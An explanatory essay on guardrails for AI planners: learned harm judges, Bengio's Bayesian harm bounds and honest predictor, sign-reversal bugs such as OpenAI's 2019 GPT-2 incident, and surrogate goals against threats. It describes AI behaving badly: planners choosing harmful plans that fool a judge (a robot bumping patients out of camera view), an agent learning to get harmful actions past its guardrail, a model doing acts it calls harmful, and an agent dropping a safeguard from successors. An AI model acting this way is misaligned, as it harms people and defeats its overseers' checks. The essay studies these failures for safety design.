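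One commenter proposed training a simple classifier to infer human feelings from the internal numbers of a video predictor, using a modest set of labelled examples. Byrnes agreed that this was standard practice but did not think it was the hard part. The judgement would also no longer be fixed, because designers would have to retrain the classifier whenever the predictor's representation changed. They could instead freeze the part of the world model that the guardrail uses, but then the robot could not improve its understanding of the things that matter most for safety.

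In another discussion of LeCun's paper, one participant doubted that anyone could reliably identify something as complex as a human being inside a changing world model. Another replied that the design would still be easier to interpret than a network that goes straight from observations to actions. Designers could trace each choice to a predicted state with a low cost, though they might struggle to work out what that state represented.

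LeCun's world models are also designed to predict an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel, because many details are unpredictable or irrelevant. Guardrails therefore cannot check anything the summary omits.

### Learned judges and the plans that fool them

If nobody can write the formula, designers can train a model on human judgements. Byrnes worked out how this might look in LeCun's design:

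1. A robot moves around at random while its cameras and microphones record.
2. People rate the video frames on several scales, some of which count in the robot's favour and some against it.
3. A network learns to predict the combined rating of any frame.
4. The designers freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

The network rates how a scene looks, which may differ from how well the people in it are doing. In Byrnes's example, an AI system straps people into beds and keeps them on drugs, and they thank it for continuing. The network might rate this scene very highly. Byrnes did not think this outcome would follow automatically, but he considered failures of this general kind likely.

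A planner makes these errors more dangerous because it searches for plans with low predicted harm, which include harmful plans that the judge rates as harmless. Suppose the hospital's judge has learned to recognise distress from patients' faces. Driving up behind patients startles them, but the robot's camera sees only their backs, so the judge detects no distress. If approaching from behind is also quicker, that plan gets the best score and the robot follows it, even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

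The search exploits errors in a world model in much the same way, but here the mistake is in the rating. The world model may be perfect, and it correctly predicts a view of the patient's back.

Byrnes expects errors in both the frozen network and the critic. The frozen network will encounter scenes unlike those it was trained on. For instance, an AI system that edits films might discover that certain textures produce extremely good ratings. The critic will encounter unfamiliar plans, especially if the system can invent technology that changes the world in new ways. Good test results offer limited reassurance about either. A judge that agrees with people about 99% of ordinary plans may be wrong about most of the plans a planner selects, because the planner does not select them at random.

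Designers can correct a learned judge by collecting ratings for the plans it got wrong and retraining it. Whoever supplies the ratings then controls the judgement. The agent can also gain some influence if its behaviour affects what the raters see. A robot that bumps patients only out of view of the cameras will get good ratings, and the retrained judge will approve of what it does.

### Recognising harm and avoiding it

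An accurate judgement of harm has no effect unless the agent uses it to choose its actions. In a UK AI Security Institute report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a language model often called an act harmful when asked about it separately, but frequently did it anyway. Telling the model that the target was a real person made it no less likely to act.

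A language model answers questions and chooses actions with the same network, but nothing in that design forces its actions to agree with its answers. A harm weight or harm limit links a planner's choices to its predictions of harm, but the link can be too weak. With a harm weight of 0, the hospital robot correctly predicts that Fast has a harm of 2 and still chooses it. Testing whether an AI system can recognise harm therefore does not show whether it will avoid it.

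### A bound on the probability of harm

In a veto system, a predictor estimates the probability that the agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to do this when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They treat harm as an event that either happens or does not. This accommodates many definitions of harm, but a bruise and a death count the same unless the designers treat them as separate events with separate thresholds.

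Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally consistent with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the others may outvote the one who is right. If it always accepts the highest estimate, it cannot underestimate the risk, but a single far-fetched theory can block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore take account of each theory's posterior probability, its probability given the data so far.

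For a proposed action, they multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts. The theory with the largest product is the cautious theory, and with enough data

P(harm | true theory) ≤ P(harm | cautious theory)

The cautious theory's product of posterior probability and predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so the cautious theory must predict at least as much harm as the true theory does. This proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. It does not specify how much data is enough.

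A robot's observations are not independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep each theory whose posterior probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. It holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if

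α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

where the prior probability is the one the theory had before any data came in. This resembles the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter, which plans for the worst case among its most probable world models, but here the pessimism applies only to harm.

Suppose the hospital robot has four theories about the corridor and is considering Fast. The figures are invented.

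| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance that Fast causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients are staying in their rooms | 0.70 | 1% |
| Patients sometimes step out | 0.25 | 5% |
| A crowd is about to arrive | 0.04 | 40% |
| The robot's brakes are faulty | 0.01 | 90% |

If the system blocks any action with an estimated chance of harm above 10%, its decision depends on how it combines the theories:

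| Method | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 4.5% | Allow |
| Bound with α = 0.1 | 5% | Allow |
| Bound with α = 0.02 | 40% | Block |
| Bound with α = 0.004 | 90% | Block |

If the true theory had a prior probability of 0.1 and the designers want to be 95% sure that the bound holds, α must be below 0.005. Only the 0.004 setting meets this condition, and at that setting a theory with a probability of 1% is enough to block Fast.

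### What the caution costs

Bengio and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever's average payout depends on a hidden list of ten binary digits, so the agent has to consider 1,024 possible lists. A payout above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the run, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. Each run lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every lever.

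Across 10,000 runs, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

The guarantee applies only at small, cautious values of α. All 1,024 lists start out equally probable, so being 95% sure of the bound requires an α below about 0.00005. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

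The threshold matters too. Even a guardrail that had the true list allowed many explosions when the threshold permitted a risk of up to 10% per pull. A 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Designers using this method need data about when harm occurs, but they do not have to write a definition of harm. One theory might predict when patients are injured, and another when the hospital records an injury. As long as the hospital records every injury, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. If the robot then interferes with the records, the data will favour the theory about records. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration until the records first become inaccurate. If the theory about real injuries also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

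### An honest predictor as a guardrail

Calculating posterior probabilities for every theory of the world is infeasible, so a practical guardrail needs an approximation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a neural network called the Scientist AI Predictor. Its training data labels most text as something a person said. If a nurse writes that the corridor is safe, the network treats the statement as an event and separately estimates the probability that the corridor is safe. This is meant to prevent the network from simply repeating what people would say. The training also never rewards the network for the effects of its answers on the world, so it should not learn to answer in ways that steer events.

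The guardrail compares acting with abstaining. For a probability of harm *p*, it uses the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and blocks an action if its log-odds exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount. If abstaining has a 1% risk of harm and acting a 10% risk, the excess is

−2.2 − (−4.6) = 2.4

Abstaining is therefore the baseline. If the patient upstairs has a 30% risk of harm without the medicine and a 10% risk with it, delivering it has an excess of about −1.35. The guardrail may allow the delivery, even though it would block another action with the same 10% risk.

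A predictor with hidden goals of its own could deliberately underestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define *R*, the paper groups all possible predictors by how badly they do on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions and the training does not directly favour this. But it does not measure either number. The result does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or questions designed to fool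 the predictor.

This second exclusion is important for planners because a search for high-scoring plans can produce questions that fool the predictor. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio acknowledged that a separately trained agent might learn from past rejections how to get harmful actions through the guardrail. He called a fully adversarial contest "hopeless" for the guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that training does not push the agent into areas where the guardrail is unreliable. The guardrail would also estimate its uncertainty and reject questions it could not answer reliably.

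Training a planner and its guardrail jointly goes against Wang and colleagues' advice to keep a planner and its safety filter separate. Joint training can help with errors that the guardrail's uncertainty estimate reveals, but an independent guardrail is more likely to detect errors that the shared network makes with confidence.

Bengio also said in the interview that nobody can write a formula for harm that works in human society. His predictor would read rules in ordinary language and account for their ambiguity. Suppose the hospital gives it the rule that the robot must not distress patients. If "distress" has two equally likely interpretations, and a delivery would certainly break the rule under one and certainly not under the other, the predicted probability of harm is 50%, and the guardrail probably blocks the delivery. Vaguer rules therefore lead the guardrail to block a larger number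 of useful plans.

Using a predictor as large as the agent would roughly double the computation required, though Bengio expects one that specialises in harm to need less. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop the system, received 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments in 2026 (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the system was still being built in November 2026.

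### LeCun and Bengio on goals

In his February 2026 post, LeCun called his recommendation "the exact opposite of Yoshua's". He argued that designers should give AI systems goals and build the systems so that they can do nothing except pursue those goals within their guardrails. Bengio wants the core of the system to have no goals, because he blames deception and self-preservation on goals that AI systems acquire in training without anyone specifying them.

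Bengio's and LeCun's designs are more similar than this exchange suggests. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he could have explained his proposal better, and that his earlier presentations had focused on predictors without goals. His next step is an agent that uses the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely. Like LeCun's agent, it would pursue goals under an explicit harm check.

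LeCun's and Bengio's proposals differ on where the judgement of harm comes from. LeCun's architecture makes the agent use its guardrails to choose actions, which addresses the gap between recognising harm and avoiding it, but people have to specify the guardrails. Bengio's predictor would infer from data what people mean by harm. Nobody would have to write the missing term for other people's welfare into the robot's objective, but the robot's safety would depend on whether the predictor had inferred the meaning of harm correctly.

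## Reversed signs and threats

An agent that judges harm more accurately can avoid it better, but accurate judgement also creates two dangers. If an error reverses the sign of the harm score, the agent looks for the most harmful plan instead of the least harmful one. And anyone who wants something from the agent can threaten to cause the outcomes it is designed to avoid.

Suppose the hospital robot's search also finds two plans with no benefit: Brush, which grazes a patient (a harm of 1), and Ram, which drives straight into her (a harm of 20). At a harm weight of 1 they score −1 and −20, so the robot never chooses them. Now suppose a programmer passes these scores to a planner that chooses the plan with the lowest score. It chooses Ram, and a higher harm weight increases Ram's lead. If the score had no harm term, Wait, Brush and Ram would tie at 0. The reversed robot would then be useless,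 but it would have no reason to prefer hurting anyone.

### The 2019 bug at OpenAI

OpenAI had a reversal of this kind while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the task, which was to continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the language model trained to maximise

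*r* − β × KL

where *r* is the predicted rating, KL measures how far the model has moved from the original GPT-2, and β sets the size of that penalty. The penalty keeps the text natural. Without it, the model produced strings of repeated words.

A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually produce incoherent text, because −*r* + β × KL rewards the model for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two flips seem to have cancelled out for the KL term, leaving −*r* − β × KL, so the model learned to write badly rated text in natural English.

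Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even cheerful ones. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening, because the rule meant to exclude such text had instead made it what the model was trained to produce.

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. With such a mechanism, any labeller could have stopped the training.

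### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

A hyperexistential risk is a risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the design of a much more powerful system should be far from any design that would cause such an outcome, so that no simple error can turn one into the other.

An agent that maximises V, an exact representation of human values, violates this principle because flipping one sign would make it maximise −V. Yudkowsky does not ask for the same distance from ordinary extinction, because he thinks any system powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target than extinction because an agent has to single them out, so designers can stay well clear of them.

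One apparent solution is to add a decoy. The agent maximises

U = V + W

where W makes some worthless object the worst thing that can exist. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number on it. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of U, the agent fills the universe with these papers. Everyone may still die, but the agent has no reason to torture anyone.

The decoy has to keep absorbing the agent's effort. If a single sheet minimized W, a reversed agent could print it and then work on minimizing V. W therefore has to fall with every additional sheet.

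Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail for another reason. The agent could work out that nobody would make these papers if it did not object to them, so it would have a reason to leave W out of any successor it built. He considers replacing the paper with an equally unimportant event that would happen at least once anyway. The agent would then have a reason to keep W, but the designers would have to give W a low enough weight that preventing the event did not outweigh everything else.

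The decoy also fails if only one component's sign flips. If an error reverses V but not W, the agent maximises −V + W, so it makes things as bad as possible for people while avoiding the papers. This could easily happen if V is a model learned from human ratings and W is a fixed line of code.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested an objective that is safe to maximise or minimise. It assigns 1 to one excellent outcome, −1 to another and 0 to everything else. A variant multiplies an ordinary score between 0 and 1 by a trivial feature that the agent can set to 1 or −1, such as the colour of a light. Suppose Careful has a score of 0.8 and the robot can show a green light (1) or a red one (−1). A robot that maximises the product chooses Careful with a green light, for 0.8, and one that minimises it chooses Careful with a red light, for −0.8. Reversing the sign of either factor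 also changes only the light. But an error inside the ordinary score, such as adding harm instead of subtracting it, would still make the robot dangerous.

Yudkowsky prefers an early system that never represents human values in full. It would avoid all large effects on the world except those its operators had approved, so it would not need a description of the worst effects. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and anything worse than death the same label. One reader objected that such a system would have no preference between the two, even if it had to cause one. Another doubted that a system could learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid, because valuing something means preferring it to something else.

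### A reversed score in four designs

The hospital robot's five plans show how much protection different designs give when only the score changes sign. In the design with a cap, any harm above 1 counts as 1, just as Yudkowsky would give death and worse fates the same label.

| Design | Normal choice | Choice with the score reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit minus harm | Fast | Ram |
| Benefit minus harm, with harm capped at 1 | Fast | Brush or Ram, which tie |
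| Harm limit of 1, score counts only benefit | Careful | Wait or Brush, which tie |
| Harm limit of 1, score is benefit minus harm | Careful | Brush |

With the cap, the reversed robot still aims to hurt someone but gains nothing extra by hurting them badly. Likewise, if an objective scores no outcome lower than death, a reversed agent has a reason to kill but no reason to do anything worse. This protection is weak because the agent also has no reason to avoid a worse outcome, and could choose one because it is slightly faster or takes slightly fewer resources.

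A limit outside the score rules out Ram whatever its score. But if the limit applies to each plan separately, the reversed robot in the last row can still brush against one patient after another. A limit on total harm over a shift would prevent this.

The limit must not depend on the component that contains the error. If the error is in the harm predictor and reverses the sign of all its estimates, Ram has a predicted harm of −20. It passes the limit, and subtracting −20 gives it the highest score in the last design. A limit with its own yes-or-no classifier avoids this problem. The classifier also needs less information about terrible outcomes, since it only has to recognise harm above 1 and doesn't have to rank Ram below a lesser collision.

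### Would anyone notice?

An agent that does the opposite of what its designers want should be easy to spot. In a forum discussion of the OpenAI bug, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant argued that people would switch such a system off. He saw a less than one in a million chance that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed, and thought the system would most likely fail to learn anything. Another participant lowered his estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000, but stayed worried because such a bug had already happened at a major AI company.

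The more optimistic participant conceded that the bug was more plausible if designers added a goal to an already capable system, but he doubted that anyone would build advanced AI that way. Many planners are built that way, with a world model trained on recorded data and a score added afterwards, so a planner with a reversed score can be good at causing harm from its first move. A short test with dummies in the corridor would reveal the problem in a hospital robot.

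Tests before deployment can't detect an error that arises later. A memory fault or a software update could flip a sign while the robot is at work. If the robot keeps learning from a database of ratings, someone could accidentally swap the codes for good and bad, and its behaviour might worsen too gradually for staff to notice at first. Error-correcting memory reduces the risk of memory faults. The robot could also score Wait and Ram before every shift and not start if Ram scored higher. This would detect a reversed total, but not a reversed term that has no effect on either plan.

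### Threats against an agent that cares about harm

Suppose a thief wants the medicine that the robot is carrying, and losing it would cost 10 units of benefit. He threatens to injure a patient, a harm of 20, unless the robot hands it over. If the robot thinks he would do it with probability *p*, and its harm weight is *w*, it gives in when

20*wp* > 10

The threat works if *p* is above 50% at a weight of 1, or above about 8% at a weight of 6. The more weight the robot gives to patients' safety, the less believable the threat has to be. The thief would have no reason to threaten patients if the robot ignored harm to them.

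A harm limit can make the robot even easier to exploit. If the limit is 1 and covers all harm that follows from a plan, whoever causes it, refusing breaks the limit once *p* is above 5%, so the robot has to hand over whatever the thief asks for. A robot with a harm weight of 1 would never give up more than 20 units of benefit. If the limit covers only harm that the robot itself does, the threat has no effect, but the robot may also ignore a patient it could easily protect.

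Yudkowsky's principle applies here too, because an agent that represents V exactly shows a blackmailer which threat would be most effective. In the worst case, the agent refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat.

### Refusing to give in

An agent known never to give in to threats should receive fewer of them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a blackmailer who can predict how an agent will respond and threatens only those who will pay. Once the threat has arrived, paying looks better than refusing, but the blackmailer made the threat because the agent reasons this way. The paper therefore recommends choosing a policy for all situations in advance, rather than choosing the best action in each situation as it arises.

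*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) applies similar reasoning to a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. Paying costs $1,000, and refusing leads to $1,000,000 in damage. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. The agent should therefore refuse even after it receives the threat and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, a policy of paying would cost less.

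Many real threateners make far more mistakes than this, or don't try to predict how their target will respond. The 2026 forum post *Iran and FDT* argues that a reputation for stubbornness protects Iran poorly because successive US governments misjudge it, and because Iran's opponents have real interests at stake and are not just blackmailers. One commenter replied that the theory recommends refusal only against opponents who can simulate the agent well and act on the result, and that this condition is almost never met.

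The agent could instead give in sometimes, but too rarely for threats to be profitable. If the thief gains 10 when the robot gives in and loses 5 when he has to carry out the threat, he loses on average as long as the robot gives in less than a third of the time. The robot would need to know his gains and losses, though, and a thief who miscalculated would still injure someone more than two thirds of the time. A patient suffers the consequences of the robot's refusal, which makes a firm policy harder to justify than when the agent risks only its own money.

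### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal changes what a threatener targets. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea, the decoy.

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines an agent that cares most about survival and adds a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make a sphere instead of threatening to kill. The agent may still lose money, but if it refuses, the result is a harmless sphere. For this to work, the surrogate goal has to meet several conditions:

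- It must not distract the agent when nobody is making threats.
- Threateners must believe that the agent really cares about it.
- It must be separate from the original goal, so that one act cannot threaten both.
- Threats against it should be about as attractive as threats against the original goal. If they are less attractive, a threatener may return to the original goal or punish the agent for the change. If they are more attractive, the agent invites extortion.

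Baumann accepts Yudkowsky's point that the agent may want to delete the new goal, but he thinks a commitment to keep it could solve this. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he describes a conflict between the first two conditions. People judge what an agent cares about by what it does, but an agent that never uses resources to prevent spheres gives them no evidence that it minds spheres. The threatener may also know privately that the original threat would take fewer resources to carry out. The agent can allow for this by making the surrogate a more attractive target, but then it loses more to extortion.

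The same decoy cannot easily protect against both threats and reversed signs. To avoid encouraging extortion, the agent should care about the decoy roughly as much as the original goal. But if the objective's sign is reversed, an agent that cares equally about both has no reason to prefer making spheres to hurting people.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an equally costly threat to harm the user. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn its own money. The model should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

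Simply telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better:

1. Ask the model whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, ask the model in a new conversation to rewrite it as an ordinary threat.
3. In a third conversation that does not mention surrogate goals, ask the model to respond to the rewritten threat.

The three-step method uses separate conversations because a model may be less likely to give in if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless. Fine-tuning on responses to ordinary threats worked about as well but had more side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but no one made a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%.

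The experiment tested only the target's side of the exchange. It did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening that instead. The models could only give in or refuse. A real business might also respond to rumours with an advertising campaign, but there is no obvious equivalent when someone burns money.

### Making conflict cheaper for both sides

Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of agreements called safe Pareto improvements, which leave every party at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without the agreement. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

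The players agree to write their moves on paper instead of carrying them out, and commit to actions and payments that turn each payoff *v* into

0.5*v* + 2.5

The payoffs of −9, 1, 3 and 5 become −2, 3, 4 and 5. The new game has the same strategic structure, so both players have reason to make the same moves as before, but a clash now gives each of them −2 instead of −9. The players don't have to agree on who would have won the original game.

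Both sides must be able to make binding commitments, which a thief in a hospital corridor probably can't or won't do. Making conflict less harmful may also encourage tougher bargaining. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first has less reason to keep them low if it knows that threats will later target a surrogate it does not yet care about.
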